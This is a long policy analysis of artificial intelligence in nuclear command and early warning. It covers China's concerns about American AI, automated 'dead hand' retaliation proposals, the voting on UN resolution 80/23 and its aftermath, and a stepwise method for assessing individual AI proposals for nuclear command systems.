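The figure is implausible as a forecast of how a president would respond to a Russian attack. A decision within 90 seconds would come long before any radar confirmation, and it would gain little because the missiles would still be almost half an hour away. The figure makes more sense for an American attack on mobile launchers, where every minute between a sighting and an order gives the target time to leave.

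According to an Arabic summary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the academy's researchers also concluded that faster American decisions would leave China's leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of their whole arsenal. The destabilising argument predicts this response. But the summary is unclear about whose decision time would shrink, so it is weak evidence that the researchers described the choice so starkly.

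The review is good evidence of fear among Chinese researchers, but much weaker evidence about American capabilities or Chinese policy. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, particularly mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers in any country also have reasons to emphasise a rival's strengths, since alarm can attract money.

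China's actions suggest that it is protecting its ability to retaliate mainly by building and spreading out weapons. It has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. AI cannot be the main cause, because *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes an expansion under way within the past decade, and some of it began before the recent studies. Fear of American AI might still make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal, as the *Times* suggested.

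China's missile silos do not move, so an attacker can find them without AI. Aiming two warheads at each would take 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed, and the attacker would still have to find the mobile launchers and submarines. But because the silos' locations are known, China also has a reason to prepare to launch on warning.

Chinese researchers are both interested in AI and afraid of it. Some of their studies examine how it could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past defences, which would mean fewer surviving missiles were needed to deter an attack. But two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. American critics have the same worry about American systems.

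### Whether confident states take fewer risks

Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that could lead to escalation at machine speed. A state with submarines safely at sea gains little from a faster but less reliable launch system, but one that fears a first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate may accept the unreliability.

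By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States, where Horowitz finds senior officials "far from enthusiastic" about AI in core nuclear tasks. General Cotton's campaign for AI decision-support tools is consistent with that finding only if the tools would not be used for core tasks. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers.

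The examples fit the rule but cannot confirm it, and Horowitz himself says there is no empirical evidence yet to settle the wider dispute. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and he offers another explanation for some of the same cases. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and might use AI to reduce the number of people who could disobey an order. Both explanations predict that Russia and North Korea would take more risks, so their behaviour cannot show which is right. China's response only partly supports the rule. Its researchers doubt that its missiles would survive, but the measures reported so far mostly add weapons and hiding places rather than hand decisions to machines.

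A government that is confident in its submarines can also trust its software too much. Horowitz thinks this danger changes over time. When a technology is new, people may expect more of it than it can do and fail to check it. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. The danger is greatest when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious reliability problems.

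Too little trust is also a problem. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loading ones that already worked. An officer who dismissed a good warning program might miss its evidence that an alarm was false. In missile warning, though, Horowitz thinks a little excess doubt could help protect against automation bias.

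Horowitz's rule also connects the two strategic arguments. If American tracking makes China less sure that it can retaliate, and less confident states automate more, American AI could lead China to automate its launch system in a way that endangers the United States. The United States would then have a selfish reason to leave China confident in its deterrent.

Some American planners would reject that conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that military planners have long considered counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. If deterrence failed, destroying some of China's missiles before launch might save American cities. Better software cannot settle the disagreement, which is partly about whether China is more likely to attack deliberately, in which case such a strike could reduce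 the damage, or to launch by mistake because it fears such a strike.

### When conventional and nuclear systems share sensors

Rules about AI in nuclear command would not cover most of the surveillance that worries China. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp revisited their earlier argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They found that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work continued on some nuclear uses, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They said nuclear-armed states had made modest progress towards agreeing on human control.

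Conventional military uses of AI can disturb the nuclear balance even if every government keeps AI out of its nuclear forces. An algorithm that finds trucks carrying conventional missiles can also find trucks carrying nuclear ones. Some missiles can carry either type of warhead, so an American strike meant to stop conventional attacks on Taiwan might destroy part of China's nuclear force, and Beijing could mistake it for the start of a disarming strike.

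Sensors can create the same confusion. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the danger anti-satellite weapons pose to satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, especially when those forces share warning systems. If AI made American infrared satellites better at defending ships against conventional missiles, China would have a stronger reason to jam them in a conventional war, and the jamming would also deprive America of part of its nuclear warning.

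Officers or software could misread the jamming of warning satellites. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an imminent nuclear attack is one in 1,000, and that an enemy planning one would certainly jam the satellites. If the satellites serve only nuclear warning, an enemy fighting a conventional war might still jam them 10% of the time, so jamming would raise the chance of nuclear attack to about 1%. If the satellites also guide conventional defences, that enemy might jam them 90% of the time, and jamming would leave the chance at about 0.1%. A program that still treated the satellites as purely nuclear would overestimate the danger about ninefold.

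Correcting the program would not remove all the pressure, because officers would still have lost the infrared half of dual phenomenology even if they guessed the reason for the jamming correctly. Horowitz suggests that faster conventional fighting need not make governments panic, since they already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war. This is less reassuring when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a conventional attack could then put nuclear forces at risk.

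Keeping nuclear-warning satellites separate from conventional systems would make an attack on them easier to interpret, but would require buying more satellites. Data fusion encourages combining the two. Correll's plan to add non-traditional sensors would make the warning network less dependent on any one sensor, but it would also increase the number of conventional targets whose loss would affect nuclear warning.

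### Automated retaliation

As an extreme way to guarantee retaliation, the Soviet Union designed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to work even if an American first strike killed the country's leaders. Accounts of how it worked differ, and Horowitz notes disagreement over whether it was ever fully deployed. In Scharre and Depp's account, someone first had to activate it. If its sensors then indicated a nuclear attack, it waited a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none came, it bypassed the normal chain of command and gave launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Russian officials said in 2011 that it was combat ready and in 2018 that it had been improved.

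The reasoning behind Perimeter was similar to the stabilising argument. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died could take longer to assess an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once. But the system also shortened the path to nuclear war if something went wrong.

That risk would be greatest during a war. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that in a given month there is a one in 10,000 chance of the sensors wrongly reporting an attack, and that headquarters is out of contact 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. Both would happen together about once in a million months. If a conventional war had damaged the communication lines so badly that headquarters was out of contact half the time, the chance would rise to one in 20,000 a month, and when it happened the junior officer would be the last check.

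In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin called for an American equivalent of the Soviet Perimeter system in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were "rapidly compressing" the time for a president to detect an attack, decide and give orders, and that the existing command system might be too slow. They proposed an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", as quoted in a War on the Rocks reply. Perimeter waited for evidence that an attack had occurred, whereas their main concern was responding before time ran out. Responding faster gives up the chance to wait, which was Perimeter's main benefit.

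*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a later War on the Rocks article defending the idea, proposes a system that would let the president direct the response personally or have the system automatically carry out options chosen in advance. It rejects comparisons with the computers in *WarGames* and *Terminator*, arguing that engineers can use AI with separate capabilities that do not evolve. This addresses the fear of a machine that develops its own plans, but a fixed program could still act on a false warning, and a president who chose the options months earlier could not have known the circumstances.

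In his 2019 reply, *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien argued that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue", partly because an enemy could destroy the sensors it depended on. Scharre and Depp want the United States to rule out such systems explicitly and respond to new missiles by strengthening its second-strike forces. Even Peters, who wants AI to help forecast China's decisions, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

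Drones that carry nuclear weapons raise a similar tradeoff. Horowitz notes that a country with few weapons might feel more secure if uncrewed aircraft or submarines could stay out for months. But nobody aboard could judge whether something had gone wrong. Scharre and Depp recall a small US Army drone that flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost contact. They want the Pentagon to pledge not to put nuclear weapons on drones that can return from patrol.

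Automation could also serve an aggressor. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, were told that a computer would launch the attack automatically if Russian sensors detected the intervention. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. Members of parliament became nine points more likely to favour backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

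The result for the public is fairly strong, but the one for politicians is uncertain. If roughly 50 members saw each version, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so the nine-point difference could be due to chance. The survey also told respondents that the automated system existed, but a real government would have to convince its enemies, who would suspect a bluff, and it would be unlikely to show them the source code.

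Schwartz and Horowitz suggest sanctions against states that build such systems and a treaty banning them, though they admit the treaty would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. They regard stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection, because a government that does not fear losing its leaders and weapons has less reason to automate its defence. Stronger forces would not deter a government that wanted automation for blackmail. Even for defensive systems, the country that feels vulnerable must be the one with the stronger forces. To reduce China's incentive to automate, the United States would have to accept that some Chinese missiles should remain impossible to find.

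## Whether the emphasis on risk is unbalanced

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often complain that public debate focuses on the risks and neglects the possible benefits. France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave this as their reason for opposing a United Nations resolution in 2025. How justified the complaint is depends on whether it concerns that resolution, the research behind it or the way governments talk about AI.

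### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 and introduced its draft on 30 October in the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the full General Assembly votes. Fifteen other states sponsored it, including Austria, Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland and Kazakhstan. None of the sponsors has nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3, including any systems that contain AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that confirm this and bar the systems from starting a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. It also calls for common understandings in treaty meetings and other existing forums,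 and puts the subject on its 2026 agenda.

Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and this one does not forbid AI in warning, planning or communications. Its demand for human control and oversight does go further than what Presidents Biden and Xi promised in 2024, because it covers the whole command system, not just the decision to use a weapon. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", so governments can disagree about how much sorting and summarising software may do before a person steps in.

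The committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* dates the vote to 6 November 2025, but the official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), dates it to 31 October, at the committee's 22nd meeting. France's statement after the vote is also dated 31 October. According to the United Nations, the full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

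Military alliances explain much of the committee vote. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, which *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, calls unsurprising. NATO's three nuclear powers voted against and its other 29 members abstained. Among other countries that rely on American nuclear protection, Japan and South Korea abstained, but Australia voted yes.

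The committee also held separate votes on two paragraphs, one listing AI's technical weaknesses and the other placing the subject on the 2026 agenda. The table shows how the nine nuclear-armed states voted.

| State | AI's weaknesses | 2026 agenda | Whole text | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | No | No | No | Potential benefits not sufficiently reflected |
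| Russia | No | No | No | Premature, and mainly a matter for nuclear-armed states |
| Israel | No | No | No | None in its speeches of 30 October and 3 November |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | No | None in its speech of 30 October |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | None in its speech of 30 October |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Needs more discussion; AI could improve NC3 |
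| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | None in its speech of 30 October |

### How states explained their votes

In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of the use of artificial intelligence applications" and repeated their earlier promise of human control. The statement covered nine drafts, with three sentences on this one, and did not name any benefits.

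Russia objected for reasons unrelated to AI's benefits. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate, its delegate said that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability, and that such talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. Russia also considered the text premature because governments do not yet share a definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, and it urged others to vote no.

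China and Pakistan spoke about other nuclear drafts at that meeting but did not mention this one. China's three abstentions reveal little, but Pakistan supported the paragraph on AI's weaknesses, so it probably did not think the text exaggerated the dangers. Four days before the vote, Pakistan had told the committee that some states emphasise AI's battlefield advantages, yet "the grave risks of its unregulated use demand our urgent attention". In a written submission, it acknowledged that AI makes military operations more efficient and warned of strategic risks if states combine it with nuclear weapons. Pakistan must therefore have had another reason for abstaining on the whole resolution.

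India and Japan both raised the question of balance. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate said that AI "could potentially have positive effects in enhancing NC3" and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India, like Russia, thought states did not yet agree on the basic concepts. Japan praised Mexico for revising the draft but abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Neither India nor Japan described a specific benefit.

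Two states that voted yes made a similar complaint. Australia regarded AI as neither good nor bad in itself and wanted more in the text about its opportunities, including any part it could play in reducing nuclear risk. Switzerland said Mexico had improved the balance during the consultations and gave this as one reason for its vote. But according to UN Transcripts, it still wanted more about ways AI could make nuclear war less likely.

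Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about AI's weaknesses. It objected that malfunction, exploitation and intrusion threaten any digital system, so the paragraph seemed to confuse general dangers with those of AI. The paragraph does include one danger specific to AI, the "hallucinations" of generative models. Switzerland also thought the wording might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. This is a fair point for most of the proposed uses, since officers and a president would have to miss a classifier's mistake before it led to a missile launch.

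Egypt had the opposite complaint. It voted yes but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament to win wider support, which the nuclear-armed states withheld anyway. It also objected to the word "possible" in the title because it considered the risks real. Zimbabwe, another supporter, agreed. Iran also voted yes but warned that reducing nuclear risk could not replace disarmament.

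### What the text and the research leave out

The three Western powers described the resolution's contents correctly. Of its nine introductory paragraphs, two describe the dangers of AI in about 130 words, and one describes opportunities in about 65. The opportunities it names all concern disarmament. For example, AI might make it easier to verify that states have given up their weapons. The same paragraph expresses a general wish that nuclear uses of AI help reduce risk, but it does not mention the possible benefits of fewer false alarms, a clearer picture in a crisis or communications that survive an attack.

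The research that warns about AI in nuclear command is more balanced. Although the main advice in Hruby and Miller's 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative is cautious, its title mentions benefits before risks, and the paper describes possible gains in some detail, including tracking hypersonic weapons. In the passage on recognising nuclear warheads, Hruby and Miller even credit AI with more than it could probably do.

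Other cautious authors, such as Shanahan, Messmer and Agahi, mostly recommend precautions, but they also acknowledge that AI could improve warning or give leaders more time.

The complaint that risk is overemphasised applies better to campaigners. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, welcome the resolution as a step towards addressing the "terrifying risks" of AI in nuclear systems, but do not discuss any gains. An earlier issue, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, reports that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in NC3, and quotes Mozambique's warning that most safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

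Whether a text is fair depends on more than how many words it gives to risks and benefits. The leaflet in a box of medicine lists far more side effects than benefits, and few patients object, because a regulator has already checked that the medicine works. No public body has made a similar check of AI in nuclear warning. If one had, a resolution devoted to the risks would be easier to defend, because delegates could look up the benefits elsewhere.

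### The complaint that benefits are missing

The complaint covers four claims. The simplest is that leaving the benefits out of the debate gives a false picture. This claim has some force even if the benefits are uncertain, because the risks are uncertain too. The Assembly wrote that AI "could" produce misleading outputs with catastrophic results, and it could also have written that AI might help officers dismiss a false alarm.

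The best reply to the charge of imbalance is that the governments that want more attention to the benefits are nearly the only ones that could document them, and they have published very little. The main public result from a working network is the Space Force's trial of its missile-track classifier, and even that announcement left out the number of real events. Diplomats from Kiribati or Malta cannot weigh a benefit that the system's owner keeps classified and does not name.

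The benefits may be real even if they are secret, but secrecy also hides failures, so outsiders should be unsure about both. The Space Force announcement shows that a government can publish a result of this kind without revealing how its satellites work. A government that complains about missing benefits would have a much stronger case for changing the text if it published a few more such figures, including the failures.

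### The complaint that refusing AI looks free

A warning about AI can make the present system seem safe by comparison. The Assembly's resolution lists ways AI could cause an accidental nuclear war but does not mention the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, none of which involved machine learning. Readers might conclude that keeping AI out has no drawbacks. Supporters of AI outside the UN raise this objection more often than diplomats do, for instance when they point out that every minute officers spend sorting data leaves the president one minute less to decide.

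Suppose AI halves the existing risk of a mistaken launch but adds a new risk of one in 100,000 a year through its own errors. The total risk would fall only if the existing risk were above one in 50,000 a year.

| Existing risk per year | Risk with AI | Effect of adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 100,000 | Falls by 40% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2 in 100,000 | No change |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | Rises about tenfold |

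On average, refusing AI leads to more deaths in the first case and fewer in the last. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the existing risk, so nobody can show which case is closest to reality. Among people who agree on how dangerous the software is, those who think the world was very lucky in the Cold War should be more open to AI than those who think the old checks worked well.

Critics reply that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to change the system. The old equipment has a long record, and engineers fixed many of its known faults with ordinary measures such as error checks and a separate test site. A trained classifier has no record in a nuclear crisis, and only its owner can test it. Its failure could kill people in countries that had no say in the decision to use it.

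The last point also counts in favor of AI, since people in those countries would be safer if it prevented a false alarm. The record of the old equipment is becoming a less useful guide, because the United States is replacing much of its NC3 whether or not it adopts AI. New digital equipment with hand-written rules will have unfamiliar faults too. It would be fairer to ask for evidence about any major change, and for more evidence when the software is harder to inspect or closer to the president's decision.

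### The complaint that robot launches distract from realistic uses

No nuclear-armed government has said that it wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, but speakers repeatedly warn against it. In the committee, Iran's delegate said that governments must never delegate nuclear decisions to autonomous systems, and Zimbabwe's said that computers should never be in a position to make launch decisions. Peters and Keay, who want AI for forecasting and simulation, want governments to discuss those uses instead. Some critics of AI also object to this emphasis, but for a different reason. The Arms Control Association has argued that agreement that humans must order any launch diverts attention from software that could give leaders false confidence.

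This complaint applies less to the resolution than to the speeches. The Assembly asks for a promise that systems will not start a nuclear decision by themselves, but it also expresses concern about distorted information and shorter response times, which are risks of decision support. The resolution lacks detail, however. Switzerland thought it did not deal with what is specific about human control over nuclear weapons, or explain concretely enough how the follow-up work should proceed.

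Defenders of the emphasis can answer that the harm would be irreversible. Governments usually improve the rules after accidents, but they might not get that chance after an automated launch. They would give up little by banning something nobody admits to wanting, and the ban may be useful later. The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, American authors have proposed a "dead hand" of their own, and the British survey suggested that automating a nuclear threat could make the public more likely to believe it.

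Irreversibility is a good argument for banning automated launch, which removes the last opportunity to correct a mistake. It is not an argument against AI in general. A war that began because tired officers believed a false alarm would be just as irreversible, so the same reasoning favours any software that has proved able to prevent such a war. Most governments have already made some version of the promise not to automate launches, so they could settle it quickly and use their meetings to discuss the harder question of what officers may let software do with a warning.

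### The complaint that talk of risk does harm

India's worry about stigma implies that frightening language could discourage governments from adopting useful software or from talking about it at all. The first effect is hard to find, and there is no public example of a nuclear-armed state delaying a warning or maintenance tool because of language at the UN. General Cotton kept asking for decision-support tools while critics warned about them. Scharre and Depp did find in 2026 that nuclear AI was a lower priority at the Pentagon, but the department was concentrating on other uses of AI. Any effect on officials' private decisions would leave little public trace, so the evidence is weak in both directions.

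The evidence on dialogue is a little better. Mexico softened its draft, which helped win Switzerland's vote. Japan still abstained but offered to keep talking to Mexico. As Egypt points out, no nuclear-armed state moved from opposition or abstention to support. A more balanced text seems to persuade some states without nuclear weapons, but nuclear-armed states appear to have other reasons for not supporting it.

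Self-interest is an obvious possible explanation, since a state that owns a nuclear command system has reason to dislike outside demands about it, whatever their tone. A second resolution from the same session can serve as a rough test. Proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, it dealt with AI in the military domain generally and led to talks on both risks and opportunities. In the committee, more than 160 states voted for it and only five voted against. The United States was one of the five, although it had supported the previous year's version. According to Bjertén and Varella, it warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology, and said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

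More attention to opportunities would therefore probably not have persuaded the United States to vote for resolution 80/23. It might have influenced France and the United Kingdom, which were not among the five. The comparison is imperfect, because the broader text dealt mostly with conventional weapons, and both countries may be more sensitive about nuclear ones.

A request for more on AI's benefits can be justified even when it comes from an interested party. Switzerland made such a request, and it has no nuclear weapons, belongs to no nuclear alliance, and voted for the resolution, so the request was not an excuse for voting no. The sponsors had interests as well. In the resolution's first line, the Assembly reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. Governments that seek abolition have a stronger argument if only disarmament can remove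 the danger than if AI might reduce it. This may help explain why the one paragraph on opportunities is about disarmament.

### The dispute in 2026

The American objection to the forum has become firmer since the vote. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the effects of AI by 117 votes to 2, with Russia, China and most American allies in favour. AP (2026) reports that the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The panel covers AI in general, but the argument applies equally to nuclear command.

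Resolution 80/23 also encouraged governments to seek common understandings at treaty meetings. The most important of these meetings, the Nonproliferation Treaty review conference, took place soon afterwards and ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The conference did not produce an agreed position on AI.

A meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June went better. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first gathering under UN auspices on military AI and international security. The meeting grew out of the broader resolution that the United States had opposed. Governments and campaigners worried that AI would speed up combat and leave less time for human judgement. Klare writes that most of the discussion was about conventional operations, though some participants warned that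 AI in nuclear command could cause escalation, and many insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions. Because the exchange was informal, states could present the benefits of military AI without having to agree on a text.

The First Committee took up military AI again in the autumn. PressAfrik's French-language report *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* says the United States told the committee that the UN was not the right setting for debating "superintelligence in the military domain". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets. Supporters of international rules are looking to a summit on responsible military AI in Nairobi in April 2027.

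India's emphasis in that debate differed from the year before. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes India's representative, Manish Tewari, as saying on 19 October that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. India had made both points in 2025, but the report does not mention the positive effects India had hoped for that year, though a news story may leave out part of a speech.

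It is unclear whether the committee voted on a new text about AI in nuclear command. Resolution 80/23 had placed the subject on the session's agenda, but the reports of the session from PressAfrik, News India Times and Jiji Press mention no such vote.

Washington and Moscow both have doubts about the UN as a forum. The United States objects to international control over AI, while Russia wants states with nuclear weapons to take the lead. That would require those states to meet, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on human control. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve. RSIS is more hopeful and thinks the resolution has created an important platform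 for continuing the discussion.

The most recent appeal came on 4 December 2026 from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an AP report in The Straits Times, the parties warned that using AI and other new technologies to detect attacks or command nuclear forces could make the weapons more dangerous, and they urged the states that have them to keep humans in control.

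Unlike the operative paragraphs of resolution 80/23, their warning mentions early warning, the task for which the Space Force has published its one encouraging trial. AP does not report any discussion of possible gains. Another 46 countries attended as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so no government that runs such systems was there to offer evidence about them.

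## Judging a specific proposal

People's views of AI in nuclear command tend to follow their views of nuclear weapons, but experts find more common ground when they discuss one application at a time. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the global risk programme at the Federation of American Scientists, noticed that such debates become "less theological and more constructive". Someone who must approve, fund or criticise a single use of AI in NC3 can work through six steps:

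1. Name the task and the present system's failure record.
2. State the benefit as a measurable change.
3. Check that independent confirmation survives.
4. Find out how a failure would show and whether operators could fall back on something else.
5. Ask what rivals will see and infer.
6. Decide in advance what evidence would reverse the decision.

Two invented proposals show how the steps work. The first is a maintenance predictor that uses temperatures, power levels and error logs from radio relay stations to recommend which parts to replace. The second is a briefing model, a language model that reads warning messages and intelligence reports during an alert and writes the one-page summary that officers read to the president.

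### Whether official rules exist

Wolfsthal wrote that remark for a February 2025 workshop where the Federation of American Scientists brought together 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. According to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), participants knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, and no American guidance for comparing AI with other changes that might work equally well. The meeting was unclassified, however, and some internal rules probably existed, since General Cotton had said in late 2024 that he had issued a document on what his command may do with AI.

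Since then the government has begun to write general rules for military AI. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, and guidance for evaluating future models, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a joint strategy for managing AI risk and standard test methods for high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The same order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. That directive mainly concerns how operators select and attack targets, so it has little bearing on either proposal.

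Congress has considered going further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan to set guidelines for AI that would "materially influence" decisions to use force. Those guidelines might cover a briefing model. But Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

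None of these measures is specific to nuclear command. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* still found that AI was entering nuclear systems without the frameworks needed to manage the consequences. As far as public documents show, the workshop's finding is out of date for military AI in general but still largely true of NC3.

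The most detailed proposal for filling the gap is *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency that maintains the warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write a common framework. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it. The framework would test how often a model invents facts, how far tired or distracted operators defer to it, and how it behaves under attack. The weakness is that Strategic Command would help write the rules, help apply them and then use the tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's remedy is the fail-safe review, in which independent reviewers periodically examine everything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

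### Lin's principles and conditions

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, starts from two extremes. Nobody seriously proposes letting a computer decide to launch, and nobody objects when an officer's word processor finishes a word automatically. Most real proposals are somewhere in between. For these, Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), offers five principles:

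1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command, and a promise to keep them "in the loop" does not specify what they must be able to do there.
2. Nobody can judge AI in nuclear command apart from the weapons, doctrine and command arrangements around it.
3. Countries should not count on agreements to limit each other's AI, because they could not verify them.
4. A country can reduce the risks of its own AI by choosing its uses carefully.
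5. AI can also strengthen human control. For example, it could flag worrying information about people with access to nuclear weapons, for a person to review, or recognise authorised staff by the way they walk.

Lin also lists six conditions that make a use less risky. The table applies them to the two proposals.

| Condition | Maintenance predictor | Briefing model during an alert |
|---|---|---|
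| Mistakes do little harm | Usually, though less so on the last link to submarines | No |
| Companies are pursuing something similar | Yes | Partly: companies summarise documents, but not during a missile attack |
| People have time to review the output | Yes, often days | No, a minute or two at most |
| There is a clear right answer | Yes: the part fails or it does not | For what a report contains, yes; for an enemy's intentions, no |
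| The system works without the AI | Yes, if crews keep a regular servicing schedule | Yes, if officers can still prepare the briefing themselves |
| Something independent limits the worst failure | Yes, backup equipment | Only until the president gives a launch order |

Lin says the conditions have no common scale, and suggests that the more of them a use meets, the more sensible it is. The predictor meets nearly all of them and the briefing model about half, with qualifications. Counting conditions is a useful start, but it weights them all equally. A sponsor could raise the briefing model's count by pointing to commercial products and keeping the old procedure, without giving the president any more time to check a claim. When a mistake could be catastrophic, a reviewer should treat a lack of time to check as an objection that the other conditions cannot outweigh.

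### Step 1: the task and the present record

A proposal can't be judged by the name of its task alone. The workshop participants put early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, while the Federation's memo puts it among the high-stakes ones, but they seem to be about different software. The participants were discussing older programs that merge streams of data by fixed rules, and the memo is about newer AI making urgent judgements. A proposal should therefore specify the kind of software, its inputs, who reads the output and how soon they must act.

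The reviewer then needs to know how often the present system fails and why, which repair logs should show for the relay stations. If most unexpected breakdowns come from one type of power supply, replacing that part might do more good than any predictor. The Federation recommends this kind of comparison, which should include simpler technology and changes in organisation or doctrine.

The briefing model has a weaker case. On Blair's schedule, the president's briefing takes about a minute, so even an instant summary would save less than that. Its sponsor would do better to argue that a clearer briefing prevents misunderstanding. But the best-known bad briefing, the 1979 call telling Brzezinski that 2,200 missiles were on their way, was wrong because the data behind it were false, not because it was badly worded. A model given the same data would have repeated the number.

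Other changes could also give the president time. Lin gives the example of eliminating missiles in silos, which would remove the need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should eliminate them. A much smaller step would be a fixed form on which officers report the satellite and radar results separately. The sponsor should explain what the model would offer beyond that form.

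### Step 2: a benefit that someone can measure

"Better situational awareness" is not a result that a reviewer can check. "A third fewer unexpected breakdowns, with no increase in needless replacements" is.

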